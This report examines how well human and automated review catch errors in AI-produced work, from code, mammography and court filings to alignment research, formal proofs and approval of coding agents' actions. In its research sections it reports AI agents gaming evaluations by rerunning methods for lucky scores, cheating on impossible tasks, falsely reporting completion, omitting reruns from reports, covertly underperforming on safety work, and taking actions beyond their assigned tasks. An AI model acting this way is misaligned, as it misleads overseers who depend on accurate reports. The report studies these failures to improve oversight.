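Reviewers gave AI-authored code some scrutiny when they looked at it. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-authored changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

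### Stronger models, same grades

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating contracts with suppliers. Each task took about 26 minutes. Some participants worked without AI, and the rest had access to one of 13 models of different strength. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. Participants were paid $15 per task, or $30 if the grade was 5 or more.

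The graders also scored answers the models produced without human involvement. Merali made this comparison only for analysis and writing tasks that needed no outside tools.

| | Average grade |
| --- | --- |
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People with weaker models | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |
| People with the strongest models | about 4.3 |

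Merali found that models working alone gained about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, but he found no such trend when people used the models. He concludes that people improved drafts from the weaker models and made those from the best models worse.

The finished work clearly lacked the stronger models' gains, but it is less clear that editing removed them. Participants used a chatbot and chose what to ask and how much of the reply to keep, rather than being given the model's finished answer to check. The models' solo answers came from a separate exercise. Someone with an excellent model could have scored a 4 by asking for help with only half the task. Merali's regression also found no trend (p ≈ 0.85), but with 13 models it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

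Grades also don't measure what share of the errors people caught. A grader who likes a polished report may not notice a wrong figure in it, so some of the models' high marks could be for style. People may have removed errors that the graders would have missed, and got no credit for it.

Participants finished sooner with better models, by about 8% for each year of model progress. They probably used some of the benefit to save time, which makes sense when pay is per task. But the bonus gave them a good reason to aim for a 5, and with the strongest models they could often have earned it by handing in the model's answer unchanged. If Merali's explanation is right, the main failure was underreliance on the model, as people replaced its good passages with worse ones of their own.

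### Reading mammograms with AI

The strongest workplace evidence comes from a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, reported by Gommers and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the usual practice, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the new procedure, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk. The AI also marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists.

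In one trial, radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The percentages depend on how the researchers know that a cancer was missed. They count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Sensitivity is then

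cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Together with the two sensitivities, this implies that screening found about 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group. Even with no fall in interval cancers, those extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers, some of which may have been slow-growing and would never have harmed the woman. The result is still good, because the radiologists at least missed no more cancers while doing much less reading.

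A person who signs off an AI-written report may not do as well as these radiologists. The radiologists looked at the original images rather than a finished draft, and answered one narrow question, whether to call the woman back for more tests. A person still read every examination, and the AI mainly decided where a second reader would be most useful. The hospital also finds out about many of its misses within a couple of years, while someone who approves market analyses rarely gets that kind of feedback.

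The trial measured how well the whole procedure performed, not how often radiologists overruled a wrong AI score. The radiologists may have deferred to the AI a great deal, and the procedure may have worked because the AI was good. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists were shown an AI's probabilities, with no change in who read which cases, and were no more accurate on average than they were without them.

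### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The legal researcher Damien Charlotin lists ten invented precedents for that case in his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which collects court decisions from around the world that deal with such errors. The database held 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

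The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes this largely to better models and tools. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a test of 20 models that fits this explanation, since the newest ones hardly ever made up a source.

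The counts for recent quarters will probably rise, because Charlotin evidently finds many decisions long after judges write them. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, it now has about 940 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than it held at the end of December 2025.

Most of these cases don't involve a professional reviewer. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) classes 64% of his 100 British entries as people or companies without a lawyer (plus a few lawyers representing themselves) and only 18% as lawyers or law firms. He includes suspected and disputed cases, so not all 100 are proven AI errors.

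Some cases involving lawyers show how a checkpoint fails. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who had used Claude to write a brief. A law clerk read the first draft and caught several fabricated quotes. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it, and the judge then found seven quotes that were either missing from the rulings or misrepresented them. The first check worked, but the corrected draft needed checking too. Masnick reports a similar case from June 2026, in which lawyers for an American campaign group filed a brief containing fake cases, then replaced it with a corrected brief containing more of them.

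Errors can also get past the judge. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge in a Georgia case from May 2026 as having relied on invented or misrepresented precedents. The state's supreme court threw out the trial court's order and sent the case back.

### Why a list of failures can't give a catch rate

Each of these cases proves that a wrong citation got through. To know how often that happens, one would need

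catch rate = caught before filing / (caught before filing + noticed in court + never noticed).

The database covers only part of the middle group. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that courts probably overlook many invented citations, that judges don't mention every one they spot, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search.

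The public record doesn't show what share of their errors law firms catch before filing, because a firm that corrects a draft has no reason to announce it. Suppose lawyers filed 2,000 errors, and courts mentioned only 1,000 of them in writing. The firms' catch rate would be 50% if they had caught another 2,000 before filing and 95% if they had caught another 38,000, but the public record would be the same in both cases.

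The list also favours errors that are easy to prove. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,609 errors in American cases. Invented cases made up 53%, misrepresented cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Anyone can discover that a case is invented by searching for it, but a judge has to read and understand a real case to see that a lawyer has misrepresented it. Hicks mentions a worse kind of mistake, an argument that quietly damages the client's position. The other side has no interest in pointing that out, so it would rarely reach a database.

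### Errors that newsrooms published

Errors in newsrooms are also hard to count. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) contains a running list of published mistakes but gives no figures for how many articles used AI or how many errors editors caught before publication, so the individual cases are more informative than the total.

In April 2026 the New York Times quoted a harsh remark that Canada's opposition leader had never made. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The paper took more than two weeks to correct the error and said in a note that the reporter should have checked the tool's output. A year earlier the Danish paper Politiken published an AI-generated fact box about an author, with mistakes about his books and prizes. Its procedures required a person to check and approve such boxes, but nobody had properly done so.

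In both cases, somebody skipped a simple check that would have found the error. This suggests that a rule requiring human approval doesn't by itself make anyone check the work. The cases are poor examples of persuasive output fooling a careful reviewer.

Science magazine's mistake was different, because its editors worked hard on the text. They published an article by someone who was impersonating a real freelance journalist and had apparently used AI to write it. The real journalist later saw the original draft, called it "dry, clunky and badly written", and said it took several rounds of editing to make it publishable. Much of the article's polish therefore came from the checkpoint itself. The editors had dealt with the writer only by email and discovered the fraud three months after publication. They found no factual errors, but two of the quotes had already appeared in other people's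 stories.

A publisher's assurance that someone reviewed an article is weak evidence that the article is accurate. Columbia Journalism Review quotes an executive at the American newspaper group McClatchy as saying that journalists had reviewed one article made with the group's AI tool and confirmed that it was factual. Other articles made with the tool contained small errors, such as the wrong day of the week.

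### References that don't exist, in journals that do

It is easier to estimate how often errors get past checks in scientific references, because a program can look up millions of titles. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some real works are missing from every index, so they treated the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT as the baseline and attributed the later increase to AI. From that increase, they estimate that four large collections of papers gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

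Zhao and colleagues then followed the references through two checkpoints. The first was moderation at arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. Invented references were 4.5 times as common in the manuscripts moderators rejected as in those they accepted. But moderators rejected so few manuscripts that an estimated 78.8% of the invented references got through. The second checkpoint was journal review. The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of those references were still there.

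Neither figure quite measures how often reviewers catch invented references when they look for them. ArXiv's moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they mostly caught invented references by rejecting papers that were bad in other ways. The journal figure leaves out every preprint that journals rejected, perhaps sometimes because of its references. It also includes some real but unindexed works, which an editor had no reason to remove. Both problems make journals look worse at catching invented references than they are. Even so, it seems unlikely that many reviewers look up the references.

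Estimates of the total are much less certain. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes a separate audit, published in The Lancet, that checked 97.1 million references in an archive of biomedical papers and identified 4,046 as fabricated over about three years. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for the same archive in August 2025 alone. The Lancet team counted individual references that it couldn't find in four databases, while Zhao and colleagues inferred their figure from a rise in the average, but this difference in method doesn't obviously explain such a large gap. Both found a steep increase from mid-2024.

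Publishers rarely correct errors after publication. At the time of the Lancet audit, they had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

### What editors see at one management journal

The best evidence from inside a journal on faults less visible than invented references comes from Organization Science. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) analysed all 6,957 first submissions since 2021 and 10,389 reviews, using software that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. The journal received 42% more submissions in the 23 months from January 2024 than in the 23 months from January 2022, and papers with substantial AI writing account for nearly all of the increase.

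The editors rejected almost all of the heavily AI-written papers, many without sending them to reviewers. The checkpoint may be working, but nobody knows how many of the rejected papers were sound or how many errors remain in the accepted ones, so neither a catch rate nor a false alarm rate can be calculated. The data do show the effort involved. Gartenberg and colleagues write that "the humans are getting tired" and call the current system unsustainable.

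Reviewers have started to use AI too. Heavily AI-written reviews were harder to read and covered a narrower range of topics, with more about theory and less about data. A reviewer who neglects the data is less likely to find mistakes that make a result false. If similar models help write both the paper and the review, the models may well miss the same errors.

AI-heavy submissions to Organization Science were harder to read by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Editors there could apparently still learn something from the prose, though bad prose made them suspicious more than good prose reassured them. This complicates a popular argument, made by Kostakos (2026) in *Ignore the Writing*, that reviewers should mostly ignore good writing because AI has made competent prose so easy to produce that it no longer distinguishes good papers from bad. The prose may become less informative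 as models improve, and reviewers would lose little by following Kostakos's advice, since the errors that matter are in the methods and data anyway.

### Feedback, checkability and workload

| | How missed errors come to light | What a reviewer can check against | Change in workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Quickly if the program breaks, otherwise late or never | Tests and the changed lines | Pull requests per reviewer doubled |
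| Business analysis | Rarely, outside experiments | Source documents, though much is a matter of judgement | Tasks took less time with better models |
| Breast screening | Later diagnoses | The original images | 44% less reading |
| Court filings | A judge or opponent may notice | Court records | No good data |
| Journalism | Complaints from readers and people quoted | Recordings, speeches and documents | No good data |
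| Journals | Seldom, and publishers rarely respond | Indexes for references, but little for the results themselves | 42% more submissions at one journal |

In these cases, checkpoints did not work best where errors were easiest to check. About four in five of the invented references got past arXiv's moderators, even though looking up a reference takes a minute. A checkpoint with AI did better than the one it replaced at reading mammograms, a skill that takes years of training.

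A likely reason is that the screening programme made someone responsible for looking at every image and cut work elsewhere to make time for it. ArXiv's moderators were not responsible for checking references. The software company did require human review but had too few reviewers, so it gave up human review for about a third of its changes. The fields differ in too many other ways to be sure of this explanation. For instance, the AI in the screening trial does one well-tested job, while a chatbot will attempt almost any task.

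Feedback may matter as much as time. A radiology department can compare its missed findings from year to year, but if no one notices a lawyer's invented citation, the lawyer may conclude that skipping the check was fine.

Software can do some of the checking. The Lancet team wants publishers to run automatic reference checks before publication, and a court could do the same with every filing. That would catch the invented cases, which are about half of the errors in the American analysis. Lawyers and judges would still have to read the real cases to find the other half.

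## How can people check work that they cannot easily judge?

Reviewers of research often can't check a conclusion with a program, as they can a citation, or learn later that they misjudged it, as radiology departments do with many of the cancers they miss. An AI agent can now write a full research paper in a few days, but an expert may need just as long to judge whether its conclusion follows, and it may take years of further experiments to show whether the conclusion is correct.

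Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, is a demanding test case. Developers want AI agents to do more of it, and a wrong conclusion could lead a developer to release a dangerous system.

### Errors that reviewers may not see

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next one is safe. The end product is a safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that this assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

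Some research tasks have clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Others require judgement, and human judgement is systematically flawed on some of them. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible aether, although they had no good evidence for it. Alignment research involves many such judgements, because nobody can safely release a powerful system to see whether it does serious harm. Researchers have to measure something else, such as honesty in tests, and then decide how much that reveals about the system's behaviour elsewhere.

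Agents trained on flawed judgements learn to produce errors that people approve of, as in any training that rewards approval. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and some of their arguments may rely on concepts that people can't follow.

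Agents built from the same model share training data and methods, so their mistakes are likely to coincide. Suppose a developer thinks a new system has a 50% chance of being unsafe, and agents then write ten papers testing it. Each test always gives a reassuring result if the system is safe, and does so half the time if it is unsafe. If the tests are independent, ten reassuring results cut the chance that the system is unsafe to about 0.1%.

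Now suppose all ten tests rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the tests give reassuring results whatever the system is like. The chance that the system is unsafe is then

(0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1) / (1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 9%.

A developer who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the danger by a factor of about 90, even if no paper contained a mistake. A thousand more papers that rely on the same assumption would still leave the chance at about 9%.

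Bowkis and colleagues have little direct evidence that AI research contains more undetected errors than human research, and such evidence would be hard to get. They cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported, 29% of the time, that it had finished. But the developers caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Two results described earlier are better evidence. After Wen and colleagues trained a model on a weak test, reviewers accepted more wrong programs, and Shi and colleagues found that the mistakes of two models overlapped more than those of a model and a person.

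In other sciences, later work corrects many errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because the first sign of an error might be a dangerous system already in use.

### Letting benchmarks decide

Some alignment research may not need people to judge each case. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator. The evaluator used three to five benchmarks, chosen in advance, to determine whether the fix had worked.

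For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The evaluator then combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. A method that scored 80%, 80% and 0% on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing only what one benchmark measured. The evaluator also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

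The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one further benchmark from them entirely. On that benchmark, the agents' top method improved on the original model for all ten faults. The best methods also worked in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea each time. The comparison favours the agents, though, because the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

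Chen and colleagues also made the agents' work easier to audit. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results and couldn't change the description afterwards. An AI monitor compared the description with the code and rejected methods that didn't match. A later search of the records found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. The search may have missed some cheating, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

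This is a good answer to Bowkis and colleagues wherever people can agree on a test beforehand. Chen and colleagues claim no more than that, and say their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. People still have to choose the benchmarks. If a deception benchmark leaves out the kind of deception that matters, the agents will spend all their effort on the wrong target. In one trial, agents that worked towards a single benchmark found no fix that carried over to other tests. People also have to judge whether a set of benchmarks measures the right thing, since no benchmark can do that for them, and this is one of the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

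### What experts found in agents' papers

Open-ended research may have no suitable benchmark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as if for a leading AI conference. The agents' two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

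In one paper, the agent wanted to detect when new data no longer resembled the data a model was suited to. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections during the project, but they listed the serious ones alongside many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers were poor, so it is unclear whether it would have recognised a good one.

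The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the faults were plain, and Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that others could judge. A harder problem is that this kind of review needs people who have already spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review is much less reliable. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

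The agents' papers were also dense and badly argued, so the study provides little evidence about whether experts would catch a convincing error. An experiment by the research group Epoch AI comes closer to testing this. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one. Both fell far short, but wrote reports that suggested success.

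Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, so chance alone could produce a better score. Fable 5's notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports gave long explanations of methods that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye say the reports weren't directly untrue, so a reviewer who fact-checked them sentence by sentence might have found little wrong. The researchers had to check every result and read the models' records.

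Reporting only the best of several runs makes a method look better than it is. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will make a useless method look about 1.5 points better than it is.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly done weaker work on some safety research tasks.

### What a computer-checked proof leaves to people

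Even in mathematics, which has the clearest standard of success, experts have had to correct AI systems' claims. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* describes OpenAI's attempts at ten research-level problems. After feedback from experts, OpenAI thought that at least five of its proofs were probably correct, but it lost confidence in another that it had expected to be correct. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that an AI verifier found significant mistakes that OpenAI's own models had missed in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it examined. A mistake in a proof doesn't always make the conclusion false, and this example can't show how often the verifier would flag a sound paper.

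An author can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a computer then checks that every step follows. But this check doesn't show whether the theorem in the code is the one the author meant to prove. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the Lean version accidentally covers only even numbers below 1,000. Lean would correctly accept a proof that tried each case, but that proof wouldn't cover larger numbers.

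Lean can check the steps of a proof, but people still have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how AI agents translated a difficult theorem in theoretical computer science into Lean, writing all of the code. The research team and an author of the original proof then checked the main statement and every definition it used, looking for unwarranted assumptions and weakened conclusions.

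The written explanation needs its own check. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who reads the paper can't assume that Lean has checked its argument.

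### The Yang–Mills committee

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the written proof was 1,147 pages long and the Lean version about a million lines. OpenAI asked a committee of five outside physicists to examine it.

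The committee's statements in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explain how its members checked the proof. They relied on the computer to check that the formal proof was valid. The members themselves checked whether its definitions and problem statements were the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean code agreed with the written argument.

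Douglas and colleagues found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak. Proving it would not have shown that the theory OpenAI's model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The proof checker Lean could not have found this problem, because a proof of a theorem that is too weak is still valid. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which no proof checker can detect either.

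The committee said on 10 November, about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, that it was satisfied. Its members could work this quickly because they didn't have to follow the whole argument, and they said they didn't claim to fully understand the written proof. So the proof is correct and establishes what the committee's tests require, but people may need much longer to learn from it.

A critical blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the official description of the prize problem rules out this weak kind of existence unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory. The objection concerns what the theorem means and does not dispute the Lean proof, so only people who know the subject can settle it. The committee is well placed to do so because one of its members, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the official description with the physicist Edward Witten. Witten, who wasn't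 on the committee, called the proof a "very important milestone".

Few results will get this much attention. By late November the committee was releasing OpenAI's remaining material marked as unassessed, and it said it couldn't promise to review everything other researchers sent in. The title of *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) describes the wider problem. In August, OpenAI had published ten results at once, each with a Lean proof, but someone still had to decide what each one meant.

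### Repeating the work and splitting the claim

Most research can't be turned into a formal proof, but other people can repeat an experiment. New runs would have exposed the lucky scores in Epoch AI's experiment, because a useless method produces no average gain when someone repeats it and reports every run.

Repeating the work catches fewer mistakes if the second team copies too much from the first. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents supplied a script that reproduced every result in the agents' papers, but the papers didn't answer the research questions. A second agent built from the same model may choose the same unsuitable data or make the same mistaken assumption. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with a model and software from a different developer and saw almost all the same failures, which is better evidence than another run of the original agent.

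A reviewer can also split a broad claim into parts that have separate tests. Take the claim that an agent has invented a better way to train a model:

| Part of the claim | How to test it |
| --- | --- |
| The improvement isn't luck. | Repeat the training and report every run. |
| It doesn't come from extra training time. | Compare scores after the same amount of time. |
| The new component causes it. | Remove the component and train again. |
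| The method is new. | Search earlier research. |

Such tests can greatly change the verdict. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement. That fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only changes that the task allowed.

One small test can sometimes disprove a large claim. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes an AI research agent that found a flaw in a published algorithm for releasing data without exposing individuals. Its evidence was a counterexample with three items, which a specialist can check without trusting the agent. Showing that an algorithm always works usually takes more evidence. Kulkarni had panels of AI reviewers examine the agent's own proofs and reports that the reviews improved the proofs but couldn't guarantee that they were correct.

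Bowkis and colleagues see two limits to splitting a claim into parts. First, some parts will still need judgement. A safety assessment might depend on whether an experiment with a deliberately flawed small model provides any evidence about a much more capable one, and experts may disagree about that. Second, someone has to recombine the parts, and if several depend on the same assumption, treating them as independent leads to the ninetyfold mistake in the invented example. Splitting is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say how often that is true in alignment research is an open question.

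### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

Experts can check clear work faster, but asking an agent to write clearly may not be enough. Kirgis and colleagues found their agents' first drafts so hard to follow that they asked for a more accessible version. Reviewers still complained about the writing in the final papers. Mathematicians have sometimes done the rewriting themselves. After an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, a group that included Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin checked and published a short version of the proof.

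A developer can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Suppose a large model solves maths problems with known answers, and a much smaller model judges whether each solution is right. The developer rewards the large model only when its answer is correct and the small model accepts it. Training that rewards approval alone would reward a persuasive wrong answer, but this method doesn't. It also gives no reward for a correct answer that the small model can't follow. In a version called a prover–verifier game, the developer also trains a model to write wrong solutions that fool the small model, then uses them to train the small model to catch such errors. The developer hopes that people will also find the resulting solutions easier to check.

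This training needs problems with known answers, and the hardest judgements in alignment research have none. A model that learns to write clear maths might also write clear and honest safety assessments, or it might only make mistaken ones easier to read. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure this directly without already being able to judge the assessments. They suggest testing new methods on questions that only experts can answer, to see whether non-experts using a method reach the experts' verdicts.

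## How much review is enough, and how can you tell that it works?

An organisation can test an ordinary checkpoint in a similar way, by giving reviewers work with known errors. But first it has to decide what they should review, because few organisations have enough people to check everything thoroughly.

### Sorting work before it arrives

The value of an extra check depends largely on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Nobody can calculate this for every output, but an organisation can sort types of work into risk tiers in advance, according to how serious an error would be and whether anyone could undo it. Here is an invented example:

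| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor harm | Internal meeting notes: automatic checks and an occasional deep check | Invitation to 50 customers: one person reads it before it goes out |
| Serious harm | Change to payroll software, with a tested way to reverse it: automatic tests, then one reviewer | Deleting the only copy of customer records: two people check separately, and either can stop it |

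Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes tiers of checking for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Actions that only read files go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review and reverse them later. An automatic classifier judges everything else, such as commands that could delete data outside that folder.

Automatic checks should come before human review wherever they can settle the question. Jarmak recommends starting with exact rules, using an AI judge for cases that depend on context, and leaving the final verdict to a named person. The automatic checks have to be very accurate if the volume is high. A check that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms for every million such actions, which could easily take up the reviewers' whole day.

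An organisation may want to move some work to a lighter tier of review once it has a good record. Jarmak advises doing this for one type of action at a time, since hundreds of safe restarts don't show that an agent can safely change passwords. Jarmak also mentions one practitioner's proposal to give an agent more freedom once people approve about 95% of its suggestions unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports this figure. The criterion is also risky because a reviewer who approves everything unread gives every agent a 100% approval rate.

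### When there is too much to review

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, describes the limit on real review with a simple inequality:

number of outputs × time each one needs ≤ reviewing time available.

If the left side stays larger for long, review becomes nominal. People still sign the work, but they no longer examine it properly.

Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day for AI-drafted briefs, and each brief needs 30 minutes. One brief in ten contains an error, which takes 15 minutes to find on average. The chance of finding it levels off as review time increases, as in Lijo's search model. The reviewer can manage 12 briefs a day, but then 40 a day start to arrive.

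| | Catch rate | Escaped errors in 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 briefs a day, 30 minutes each | 86% | 16 |
| 40 briefs a day, 9 minutes each | 45% | 220 |
| 40 briefs a day, 12 checked for 30 minutes and 28 approved unread | 26% | 296 |

The number of briefs rises just over threefold, but escaped errors rise more than thirteenfold. Checking 12 briefs properly and approving the rest unread lets even more errors through if all the briefs are equally risky. A cap on the reviewer's workload therefore helps only if the other briefs wait, go to someone else, or matter so little that they can go out unchecked.

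Naito's argument is theoretical but draws on research about patent examiners. When a promotion left examiners less time for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Hiring more reviewers may not help for long. If the workload grows by 30% a year and reviewing capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. Naito proposes capping how much work enters review, measured by features a computer can count, such as pages and references. In a simulation with assumed growth rates, the cap delayed overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone. However, good and urgent submissions may also have to wait.

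### Approving an agent's requests

Programmers who use AI agents may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

A test with planted requests is more informative. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

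The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit may explain this drop, but shorter sessions alone would not have fixed the problem, because most testers missed the command even early on.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, although it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

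Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a command, or because people have stronger preferences about plans. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine but allows any code in the file to run. The paper analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval.

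People did better in an experiment that described each action in plain language. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who separately approved or refused each action blocked about 60% of these overreaching actions.

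The plain wording may have helped, but there were also few requests, and many of them were suspect. Some people may have welcomed the extra help. For example, 88% of this group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as a miss because nobody had asked for the call.

Yan had another group set rules in advance for four types of action, such as spending money. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Overall, this group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that judged every action. Yan assigned some later participants only to the rules group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

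If reviewers tire, asking them about more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to 20%. 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the system asked the reviewer about all 125 actions, compared with 42% when it asked about only the riskiest 64%. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, and no people took part. Anthropic's testers did get worse over time, but their initial performance was far from perfect.

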